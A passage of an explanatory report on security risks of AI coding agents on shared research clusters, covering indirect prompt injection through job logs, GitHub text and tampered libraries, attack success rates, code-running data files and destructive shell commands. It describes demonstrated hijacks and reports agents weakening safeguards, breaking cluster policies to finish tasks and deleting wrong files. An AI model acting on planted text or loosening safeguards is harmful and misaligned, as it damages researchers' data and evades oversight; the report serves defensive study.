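# Security risks of AI agents with shell, file, package and credential access in scientific computing

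## How AI agents work on scientific computing systems

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program called the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two common harnesses. A harness lets the agent run shell commands (typed instructions that control a Unix machine), edit files, install software, run notebooks and use any passwords or keys the researcher has stored. Much of computational science consists of typing commands and reading the output, so these tools suit it well. They also create a security problem, because the agent can take a harmful action, either by mistake or because someone caused it to. On a laptop the damage falls mostly on one person, but many researchers work on machines they share with thousands of others.

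### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to "find out why my simulation failed". This is an ordinary request, and NERSC, the US Department of Energy's supercomputing centre in Berkeley, includes explaining failed jobs among the tasks that suit an agent.

The harness combines the request with other text, such as its standing instructions, a description of the available actions and perhaps a file of project rules, and sends it all to the model. The model usually runs on a different computer from the harness. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes this arrangement for the University of Southern California's clusters, where the command-line tool runs on the cluster under the user's account and the model runs in the provider's cloud.

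The model replies with a proposed command, such as one that fetches the accounting record of the failed job. OpenAI explains that a separate program, here the harness, has to execute the command and return the response. Depending on its settings, the harness runs the command at once or first asks the user to approve it. The command then runs as an ordinary process belonging to the researcher. The harness adds the output, which might show that the job ran out of memory, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. On the next pass, the model may propose reading the job script and the end of the error log, then editing the memory request and resubmitting the job. The prompt grows with every pass, and a single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of passes.

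This example shows most of the security problem. The model receives the researcher's request and the contents of the error log in the same stream of text, though the researcher wrote only the request. The operating system checks every command against the permissions of the researcher's account. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a position paper on agents in high-performance computing, Li (2026) points out that a file-permission check cannot distinguish an action the user requested from one the agent derived from text in a log.

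Each pass also sends material off the machine. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), states that "every prompt an agent sends to a hosted model is a disclosure." According to USC CARC, the harness sends the prompt, relevant file contents, proposed changes, command output and error messages, but not the whole project. Encryption protects this material in transit, but the provider can read it on arrival. Retention periods vary by provider, and *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing's guide for users of the Finnish university's Triton cluster, gives up to five years for Claude and 30 days for OpenAI. Chatbot users decide what to paste in, whereas an agent's choice of files and commands largely determines what is sent, which could include a failed job's script that may well contain unpublished parameters or an access token.

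Some sites can avoid that disclosure. Stanford University documents harnesses that connect to a model running on a GPU node in its own cluster. This keeps the model traffic on site, but the agent's commands may still send data elsewhere.

### Clusters, allocations and shared storage

Large simulations usually run on a cluster, also called a high-performance computing (HPC) system, which consists of many linked computers shared by many researchers. The researcher connects over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, to a login node, a shared machine for editing files, installing software and submitting jobs. A job is a script that requests processor cores, memory, sometimes GPUs, and a maximum running time. The scheduler, usually Slurm, holds the job in a queue until suitable compute nodes are free, then runs it on them. The hours it uses are deducted from the project's allocation,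 the amount of processor or GPU time the site has granted it. An agent that resubmits the failed simulation can therefore harm the whole project by using up its shared computing time, even if the agent changes no files.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a high-performance computing system into four zones. The access zone holds the login nodes, the management zone holds the scheduler and the administrators' services, the computing zone holds the compute nodes, and the storage zone holds the shared filesystems. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. An agent started on a login node begins in the access zone, but it can reach the other three through its user's everyday commands, which submit work to the scheduler, start programs on compute nodes,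 and read and write the shared storage.

A mistake or an attack on a cluster differs from one on a laptop because the cluster is shared. Guo and colleagues note that users of the same access node can see one another's commands and jobs, and that a network port one user opens may be usable by others. Often only file permissions and the operating system's enforcement separate one user from another. Even a legitimate operation, such as listing a directory with millions of files, can slow a parallel filesystem until it stops serving other users. Sites often do not back up user data by default, so an accidental deletion may be permanent.

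Researchers commonly belong to several projects, and one login gives access to all of them. In Li's example, a user belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in A. If the log contains planted instructions, the agent may read B's files or launch an unrelated job, and the system will record only permitted activity by that user. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent, meaning one with valid credentials that injected text has diverted from its task, while the account still permits each action. Li reports no attack success rates, so the example shows that current controls allow such an event, but not how often it happens. Such broad access matters even without an attacker. USC CARC chose to block destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory even where the Unix permissions would have allowed them.

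### Where the harness runs

The word "agent" hides a practical question, which is on whose machine all this happens. Three set-ups are common.

| Set-up | Harness runs on | Commands run on | Material sent to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a laptop, without access to the cluster | Laptop | Laptop | Local files and output that the agent reads |
| Agent on a login node | Login node | Login node, and compute nodes through submitted jobs | Cluster files and output that the agent reads |
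| Agent on a laptop, reaching the cluster over SSH | Laptop | Laptop and, usually, a login node | Local and cluster material, the latter by way of the laptop |

When the harness is confined to a laptop, the researcher writes code locally, copies it to the cluster and submits the jobs. MIT CSAIL considers this the right choice in almost every case. The agent cannot overload a login node or delete a colleague's data, provided that it has no route to the cluster. This needs checking because SSH keys usually sit in the home directory, and Aalto Scientific Computing warns that pointing an agent at a project directory does not necessarily keep it out of the home directory. The set-up also suits the failed simulation rather poorly, since somebody has to fetch the logs and data from the cluster.

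An agent on the login node has direct access to the logs, the installed software and the scheduler. It also competes with the node's other users for resources. People sometimes run an agent there without realising it. When the editor VS Code connects to Triton by remote SSH, its window is on the laptop, but its server process and any coding-agent extension run on the login node. The Claude Code desktop app works the same way over SSH. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* explains that on Perlmutter, the centre's main supercomputer, the agent process runs on the login node and the app is only the interface.

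Computing centres disagree about the remaining arrangement, in which an agent on a laptop issues commands to the cluster over SSH. *Running Agents*, from Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC), recommends it over running the harness on a login node. In Purdue's version, an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard) runs on the researcher's own machine and sends commands over the existing SSH connection. Purdue RCAC's *Local, Targeting the Cluster* lists two advantages: the arrangement creates no new credentials, and it gives the agent exactly the user's existing access. NERSC warns against the same kind of connection because the agent appears on Perlmutter as the user and escapes the centre's safeguards for agents.

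Both descriptions are accurate. Purdue is describing the account's authority, which is the same wherever the harness runs. NERSC is describing the extra controls a site can apply to a harness running on its own machines. At USC, those controls are files installed on the cluster's nodes, which a harness on a laptop would not normally load. A site that wants to apply its own rules to agents therefore has some reason to prefer that they run on its own nodes, even though a laptop looks safer. According to Duke University's *Access via AI Agents*, a local agent's commands still run on the shared login node if the agent connects to it directly, but a special SSH address sends them to a compute node instead.

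### The Harvard measurement

In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured agent activity on Harvard's FASRC production cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The cluster has more than 1,740 compute nodes and 2,000 GPUs. In those weeks, 1,611 users submitted about 7.09 million jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours.

Agents work under their users' accounts, so no log directly records whether a person or an agent issued a command. Every process on a Unix machine is started by a parent process, so the researchers traced each process's ancestors to infer which it was. They labelled a process on a login node agent-driven if it descended from a recognised agent harness, and human if it descended from an interactive terminal session with no harness among its ancestors. They excluded all other processes. To trace ancestry, they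 took a full snapshot of each login node every five minutes and ran a lighter monitor that read the process table five times a second. They combined this data with the scheduler's records of jobs and GPU use.

Agent users made up 19.5% of the observed users, but their accounts submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU time and 29.1% of the processor time. Zheng and colleagues attribute these shares sometimes to agents and sometimes to users running agents. The second wording is safer because a person who uses an agent may also submit jobs by hand. Call rates compare agent and human activity more directly. Agents issued a median of 3.53 calls a minute, about 21 times the human median of 0.17.

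The researchers name two limits. First, agent users and other users are different populations, so part of the gap may reflect who takes up agents. Perhaps the cluster's heaviest users were the first to install them. This is a serious problem for the job and GPU shares, which do not show that agents caused the extra work, but a difference in users seems less likely to explain the twenty-fold difference in pace. Second, sampling misses short-lived processes. The researchers do not expect this to bias the results, but if it does, it more likely undercounts agents, because they make heavier use of quick file and text utilities that can start and finish between two samples.

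The ancestry rule misses agents whose harness runs on a laptop and sends commands over SSH, because no process on the login node descends from the harness. The rule would exclude those commands, or count them as human if they came through a terminal session. The 19.5% is therefore probably a low estimate of how many FASRC users worked with agents that summer. It also covers only one university and less than four weeks, so it doesn't establish a rate for clusters in general.

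For security, the pace of agents' commands matters more than the shares. Agents on FASRC kept working through nights and weekends, and the median age of an agent process was 7.5 days. A researcher inspecting every command would have to read one every 17 seconds, including overnight.

### Hostile text, hostile code and the agent's own error

An agent's action can go wrong for three separate reasons, and the failed simulation can illustrate each of them.

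Hostile text is text the agent reads that the user did not write but the model treats as instructions. Planting such text is usually called prompt injection. The text might be in a job's error log, a README file or a web page that the agent consults about an error message. It is harmless until a model acts on it, and a person reading the same log would probably just find it odd.

An agent that concludes a library is missing may install a malicious package from a public registry. Once it runs, the package can copy the researcher's keys. This attack doesn't require deceptive instructions to the model, and the same package would harm a researcher who installed it by hand. Guo and colleagues listed malicious downloads by authenticated users as a threat in 2024, without referring to agents. Agents add to the risk because they may install packages on their own initiative, as Aalto Scientific Computing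 cautions, before anyone checks the package's name.

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. NERSC reports that models commonly invent Slurm options, confuse login-node work with compute-node work, and mix up home, scratch and project storage. An agent might, for example, conclude that a simulation failed because it ran out of disk space, then clear the wrong directory.

Defences differ in which of these causes they address. A filter that recognises planted instructions does not prevent a mistaken deletion, and vetting packages does not remove instructions planted in an error log. A backup can restore deleted files whatever the cause, but it cannot undo the theft of a key. Limits on what the account's processes can read, write or contact work against all three causes, at least in principle, because they do not depend on why the agent issued the command. The causes can also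 combine. Planted instructions may lead an agent to install a malicious package, and an agent that misremembers a package's name may install one that an attacker has registered under the wrong spelling.

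## Hostile instructions in fetched material, shared files and job logs

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker plants instructions in material the model will later read, instead of typing them into the conversation. On a cluster, the indirect kind matters most, because an outsider cannot type into a researcher's session but may well be able to influence a file that the agent opens.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

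A model receives the user's request and a job's log as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes its next output from the whole sequence. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to give outside material less authority, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the consequences in 2023. According to Li's summary, instructions embedded in retrieved content changed the behaviour of applications built on language models and led to data disclosure or lasting compromise.

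Ordinary processors once had a similar weakness. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers found ways to make them execute data. Hardware designers responded by adding a marker for regions of memory that the processor must never execute. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this marker with training a model to ignore instructions in data. The processor enforces the marker whatever the data contain, but the model ignores instructions only with some probability, which depends on the wording. If it ignores them 99% of the time, an attacker can search for wording that falls in the other 1%.

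Perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because an agent often has to follow text that its user did not write. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which has to change what the agent does for the agent to learn the tool. A researcher who asks an agent to install a simulation package presumably wants it to follow the installation page, and a rule against obeying anything in a file would prevent that. The agent has to judge from the meaning of outside instructions which ones serve the user's request.

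Language models are poor at judging whether instructions are hostile, even when that is their only task. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents and used language models to sort the results before checking them by hand. Of 1,019 items that the sorting model had labelled as attacks, only 32 were. Another 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The model had also put 11 real attacks in a less serious category. It saw little besides the hidden text, the title and the repository's name, so a model with more context might do better. However, an agent that meets such text while debugging has to judge it in the middle of another task.

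### Text from outside the cluster

Agents on research clusters read a lot of outside material. Zheng and colleagues found that 77.2% of agent users on the login nodes of Harvard's FASRC cluster fetched something external, and 13.1% did so more than a hundred times. They found that 58.1% cloned or installed code from a code host or package registry, 37.5% fetched or downloaded something else from the web, and 15.6% ran a web search. The groups overlap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that planted text is more likely to arrive in a README, the body of an issue (a bug report or request), a docstring (an explanatory note inside source code) or a setup script than in a search result. The search figure may be somewhat low, because a harness can have the model provider run the search without starting a process on the login node.

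These percentages measure exposure, not compromise. Fetching a clean repository does no harm, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how much of the fetched material contained hostile text.

Nakibly and Babo scanned about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments for text that GitHub stores but does not display on the web page. An agent that receives the raw file still reads this text. They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to agents, of which 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items scanned. Projects had written two thirds of the passages to coordinate their own agents. Among the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, only four contained attacks.

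A researcher who clones a popular library is therefore unlikely to meet a hidden attack in its README. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were instead aimed at an agent that the project itself ran, such as one that sorts incoming bug reports, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. When Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. It carried out none once they stripped the hidden comments from the text, so stripping comments is a simple defence for any harness that reads GitHub.

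The count excludes visible instructions, which agents can also act on. It is also weak evidence about research code, much of which sits in repositories with few stars. People also plant instructions for reasons other than theft. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reports that in 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added undisclosed instructions for coding agents to delete the library's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but other agents did not.

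Papers and datasets can also carry hostile instructions, though there is less evidence about how often they do. An agent reads a paper as extracted text, which can include passages that a human reader would not notice on the page. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of job applications that found injections in about 1% of résumés, a much higher rate than they report for attacks on GitHub. Applicants gain directly if an AI judges them favorably, and some researchers may be tempted to put injections in their papers for the same reason. Dataset metadata (titles, column descriptions, free-text notes) is an even simpler place to put instructions, because the depositor writes it and an agent has to read it to interpret the data.

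### Text already on the cluster

Li classifies attackers by what they can influence, and lists five footholds. None of them requires breaking into anything.

| Foothold | What the attacker can do | Where it occurs on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Write or influence a scientific file that the agent will read | Simulation log, metadata field, README, result file |
| C2 | Influence output connected with the scheduler | A job's output and error streams, diagnostics from a wrapper script, accounting notes |
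| C3 | Control a tool's description or its output | Build helper, file converter, software module description, MCP server |
| C4 | Write to shared storage or shared state on a node | Scratch space, cache, collaboration folder |
| C5 | Control or hijack another agent | Message between agents, intermediate file |

Job logs are the hardest of these to discard as untrusted, because they contain the evidence a debugging agent needs. A program may print the header of its input file or the description of a dataset, so a person with no account on the cluster could conceivably get a sentence into a job's log. Li adds that an agent reading a log is likely to have access to scheduler commands, and a planted instruction could make it use up the project's allocation on repeated jobs.

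An attacker can also leave instructions in scratch space, the large temporary storage that jobs write to. Text placed in a cache or at a predictable output path stays there until an agent reads it, perhaps weeks later. This route usually requires an account at the site and a folder with loose permissions, so it is open to fewer attackers than the first.

A tool's description can mislead an agent before the tool runs. Li cites work by Shi and colleagues showing that a crafted description alone can steer an agent towards a tool the attacker controls. On a cluster, the equivalent text describes a software module or an MCP server, and researchers often trust it because that is the local custom.

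Several agents can together leak data through actions that each look ordinary. In Li's account, one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends material to an approved model service. A reviewer who read each agent's log separately would probably see nothing wrong.

### A hijack that breaks no permission

In describing the hijacked authorized agent, Li assumes that the user deliberately starts the agent for a specific task and that its access is valid and correctly configured. Li also assumes that the scheduler, the cluster's control software and any monitoring are trustworthy. The attacker in this scenario has no administrator access, has not altered the model, and can only influence content that the agent reads, runs or receives during the task.

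These assumptions exclude privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights the account did not have, for example by exploiting a flaw to become the administrator. Site staff can usually stop this by patching the flaw. When an authorized agent is hijacked, they have no comparable flaw to patch, because the file permissions and the scheduler worked as designed. The agent oversteps the task its user assigned, and conventional cluster controls do not record what that task was.

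The table follows Li's example of projects A and B, in which planted text sits in the log of A's failed job.

| What happens | Check that applies | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user logs in and starts the agent | Authentication | The login is genuine, and the user meant to start the agent |
| The agent opens the failed job's log | File permissions | The user may read project A's files, and the task requires it |
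| The planted text diverts the agent, which opens project B's data | File permissions | The user also belongs to project B, and the system has no record that this task concerns only A |
| The harness adds project B's data to the conversation and sends it to the model | Network rules and monitoring | The site permits this model service, and the request is encrypted like the earlier ones |
| Staff review the records afterwards | Accounting and action logs | The logs show permitted actions under the user's name, without the reason for them |

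Only the third step depends on the model. If the model disregards the planted text, the attack ends there, but the site's own controls will have done nothing to stop it. If the model follows the text, project B's data go to a company that B's data agreement may not allow to hold them. The attacker may still not have seen any of the data. To get the data to the attacker, the agent would have to do something further, such as write a summary into a folder that the attacker can read, and the user's permissions might well allow that too.

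Li proposes a benchmark, TaskBound, to measure how often such attacks succeed. Neither Li nor Zheng and colleagues report a confirmed hijack on a research cluster, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. In a real case, as in the last row of the table, staff could see that an account had opened project B's files, but they would need the agent's conversation and the original log to learn why.

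### Two demonstrations

Demonstrations on ordinary machines show that an attacker needs little access. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes one that the company's researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They created a fake Python data-analysis library, PyCronos, and played an outsider who wanted to run code on its maintainers' computers but could only open issues and submit pull requests, as anyone can on a public project.

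The researchers planted an issue containing a false bug report, then asked a demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent to help resolve the open issues. The agent followed the report and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Cursor, an AI code editor, warned the user that the same report was dangerous and refused to follow it, so the researchers moved the harmful code from the report into a software package that they proposed adding to the project. When they asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, and code that ran during installation gave the attacker control.

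Cursor refused the first attack, which contained text that looked dangerous, but failed to stop the second, which contained hardly any. This suggests that filters can miss attacks with little suspicious text. The experiment with Anthropic's demonstration agent is old by the field's standards, and Anthropic had released the agent with a warning to run it only in isolation. NVIDIA does not report success rates.

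AI Now's "Friendly Fire" (2026) asked newer agents to test the security of a library that had been tampered with. The researchers copied geopy, a real Python library for looking up geographic coordinates, and added a disguised malicious program and documentation that made it seem part of the project's routine checks. Claude Code ran in its auto mode and Codex in its auto-review mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow certain actions. Both agents ran the malicious program without asking.

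AI Now built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library but ran the program anyway. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The researchers stopped once the program had run and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

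AI Now advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Taken literally, this would rule out most debugging on a cluster, where an agent has to read logs and run commands. NVIDIA instead recommends designing on the assumption that injection will succeed. It advises restricting the agent's autonomy, requiring a person's approval for sensitive commands, and confining fully autonomous agents to an isolated virtual machine with little network access and little data. This seems more practical for researchers, though it gives up some of the convenience that led them to install an agent.

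### How often injection succeeds

Earlier measurements came from office work. Li describes AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases covering email, banking, travel and workplace applications. The benchmark measures both task completion and attack success, so an agent can't score well simply by doing nothing. It contains no scheduler, project allocation or shared filesystem. Fixed tests have also lost much of their value for the strongest models. Anthropic states that its Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection, and it now relies more on adaptive attackers.

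An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which are separate safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering.

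| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with at least one success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

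Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of individual attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have breached about 27, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. A low average success rate may therefore hide a kind of task on which the agent is much weaker. The attacker breached more scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on than with them off, but the counts are so small that this difference is probably noise.

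Anthropic published these results about its own products. The attacker reused methods it had learned against earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better. But few real attackers could rehearse on the exact scenario or try 200 times unnoticed.

Attack success rates differ more between companies' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic later ran a follow-up benchmark from Gray Swan and its partners, which covers coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts allowed, attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested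 the Claude models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models came close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The tracker does not report coding results separately. Still, it suggests that computing centres may have to trade security for privacy. A site that runs a model on its own GPU nodes to avoid sending prompts to an outside company will generally need an open-weight one,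 and planted text may divert that agent far more easily.

Attack success depends on the harness as well as the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on repositories containing poisoned files. One task was to prepare the software environment, which researchers ask for after cloning someone's code. Attacks on this task succeeded in 31.0% of runs for GPT-5.4 in Codex and 17.1% for the same model in another harness, OpenCode. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code was 5.6%. The rates also changed with the user's phrasing. A vague request with typing errors raised the Claude Code rate to 14.3%, and a terse one lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 in Codex to 17.5%.

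*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard injection attacks succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 30 cases, the size the benchmark uses for each of its other attack routes. If the set is that size, the difference is two cases. Claude Code also completed 36.7% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so attacks may have succeeded less often against it partly because it got less done.

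*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for auto mode and reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test used a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger is a specialist who had studied the product. Published rates are a reasonable guide to which models resist injection better, but a poor basis for deciding that an agent can safely hold the credentials for every project on a researcher's account.

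### Data files that run code when loaded

Some data files can run harmful code when opened, even if the model isn't misled by anything written in them. Python's pickle format, the usual example, saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a pickle file can therefore run any code its author included, with all the permissions of the account that opened it. Python's documentation includes a warning to load only trusted pickles. Researchers still exchange them, sometimes unknowingly, because joblib files and many older PyTorch model checkpoints use pickle internally.

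An agent makes this old problem somewhat worse because, when asked what an unfamiliar file contains, it may load the file in the same account that holds the researcher's keys. Even a model immune to prompt injection would be exposed, since the code runs before the model sees any output.

Safer formats store values without instructions for rebuilding objects. CSV, JSON and Parquet suit tables and records, HDF5 and NetCDF suit large scientific arrays, and safetensors suits the weights of machine-learning models. Some loaders also restrict what they load by default. NumPy does not load pickled objects unless the user allows it, and recent versions of PyTorch load only a limited set of object types. A user or an agent can switch these protections off, and an agent might do so to clear an error message. Zheng and colleagues saw agents at Harvard weaken other safeguards when something blocked them.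 If the data exist only in a pickle from a stranger, a researcher can convert the file inside a sandbox that has no credentials or network access.

Switching to a file format that isn't designed to run code on loading removes the built-in way to do so, although a bug in the software that reads the file could still let code run. The switch doesn't keep out hostile text, which can sit in the free-text attributes of HDF5 and NetCDF files, such as units, comments and processing history. An agent will usually read those attributes first.

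## Shell commands and the job scheduler

When an agent goes wrong, whether because of an attacker or its own mistake, the damage depends on what it can do. On a cluster, its two broadest abilities are running shell commands and submitting jobs.

### What a shell gives an agent

The shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. A harness also has built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files, and it can check each use because it carries out the operation itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six harnesses and found that these tools cover only a fixed set of operations, so agents use the shell for the rest.

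An agent with shell access can run any program and open any file that its user account can. These files include a project's shared data, which project members often access through a Unix group.

An agent can also combine commands. A loop repeats one command for every file in a directory, and a pipe passes one program's output to another, so a single line can alter thousands of files. The effects can outlast the session. A background process may keep running after the researcher closes the harness, and a line added to the shell's startup file runs at every later login, even when the researcher isn't using an agent.

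### Weakened safeguards

Zheng and colleagues saw agents on Harvard's cluster respond to errors by weakening the safeguards that had produced them. Some ran `chmod 777`, which lets every user of the machine read, change and run a file. This hardly matters on a personal laptop, but on a cluster it may let other users replace a script that the researcher will run later, if they can reach its directory.

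Other agents switched off certificate checks, which confirm that a download comes from the intended server. Without these checks, someone who can interfere with the connection can substitute another file. Agents also piped downloads straight into a shell, so scripts from the internet ran before anyone could read them.

People do all of these things too, and many software projects recommend the piped download as their installation command. Zheng and colleagues report no counts for these actions and no comparison with humans, so their observations show that agents weaken safeguards but not that they do it more often than researchers. The team also saw agents break cluster policies to finish a task. A person who loosens a file's permissions knows about it, but an agent may do it during a long session that nobody reads.

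### Deletions and process kills

For destructive commands, Zheng and colleagues do give counts for both groups.

| Command | Agent events | Agent users | Events per agent user | Human events | Human users | Events per human user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` (delete without asking) | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |
| Process kill | 5,612 | 140 | 40.1 | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` (discard uncommitted work) | 1,726 | 209 | 8.3 | 141 | 31 | 4.5 |

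These counts do not measure damage. An agent that compiles and tests code all day routinely removes many temporary files and stops stalled programs. An `rm -f` event may not have deleted anything, because the `-f` option makes `rm` ignore files that do not exist, according to *rm*, the GNU manual page for the version of the command on most Linux systems. Agents have a good reason to use the option, since it also suppresses confirmation prompts, which can stall them.

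Agents issued commands at about 21 times the human pace, so fewer than six times as many deletions per user does not suggest that they are unusually prone to deleting. The first ratio compares rates per minute and the second compares totals, but together they make the raw gap in deletions look less alarming.

The human figure for process kills is probably too low. In Bash, the usual shell on Linux, `kill` is built in, so a person who types it at a prompt starts no new process for the Harvard monitor to record. Pressing Ctrl-C leaves no record either. But an agent's harness commonly starts a new shell with the command in its arguments, which the monitor can record.

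Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described a demonstrated attack. Among those 207 reports, 44% involved writing, such as replacing a source file with a stub, 39% involved deletion, and the rest involved leaked secrets. A rule that guards only against deletion would therefore miss the most common kind of harm. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved full or partial permanent loss.

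*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents of all kinds, 72 of which caused harm outside a test. In 25 of the 199, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong path or environment. Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate, because people don't report the commands that agents run correctly.

### The unset variable

One deletion error is easy to make and easy to prevent. An agent might clear a scratch directory by storing its path in a variable called VAR and running `rm -rf $VAR/`, where `-r` tells `rm` to delete a directory and everything in it. Zheng and colleagues found that VAR was unset in 3.5% of the uses of this command. They do not explain why, but one possible cause is that many harnesses start a fresh shell for each command, so a variable set in one step no longer exists in the next.

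Bash replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the command that Zheng and colleagues report becomes `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete the root directory, which contains every other directory on the machine. According to GNU's *Treating / specially*, `rm` normally refuses to operate on any directory that resolves to `/`, so this exact command would usually have failed harmlessly. However, small variations of the command bypass this safeguard.

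| Command as written | What runs if VAR is unset | Result with GNU's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf $VAR` | `rm -rf` | Nothing happens, and no error appears |
| `rm -rf $VAR/` | `rm -rf /` | `rm` refuses |
| `rm -rf $VAR/*` | `rm -rf` on each item directly under `/` | Deletes whatever the account may delete |
| `rm -rf $VAR/data` | `rm -rf /data` | Deletes whatever the account may delete there |
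| `chmod -R 777 $VAR/` | `chmod -R 777 /` | Opens every file the account owns that the command can reach |

On a cluster, the third command would delete research files but not the operating system, which an ordinary user cannot delete. It would remove everything the account had permission to remove in the home, scratch and project directories, including colleagues' files in directories the group can write to. The last row follows from an old convention that `chmod`, unlike `rm`, accepts the root directory by default, according to GNU.

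Undefined variables in a shell script have already caused a large data loss at a supercomputing centre, though no AI agent was involved. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups, four of which could not restore their files from backup. In a statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the supplier HPE said it had overwritten a shell script while it was running. The shell loaded the new version partway through, which left some variables undefined and caused the script to delete the wrong files. An agent that edits a helper script while a job is using it could cause the same fault.

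If a script contains the line `set -u`, Bash treats an unset variable as an error and stops the script there, as GNU's *The Set Builtin* explains. In an example from wipu (2010), *Robust expansion (i.e. crash) of bash variables with a typo*, one missing letter in a variable's name changes the path to be deleted from a cache directory to `/bin`, and `set -u` stops the script before the deletion. The Wooledge wiki's *What are the advantages and disadvantages of using set -u* points out that the setting also breaks some correct scripts.

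`set -u` does not catch a variable that exists but is empty. Writing `${VAR:?}` in place of `$VAR` stops the command whether the variable is unset or empty. It also suits agents better, because the check is part of the command and does not depend on a setting made in an earlier shell. Neither method helps when the variable holds the wrong path. Zhong and colleagues include a report of an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the home directory. Only a backup or a limit on what the agent can write to helps with such errors.

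### Submitting, cancelling and resubmitting

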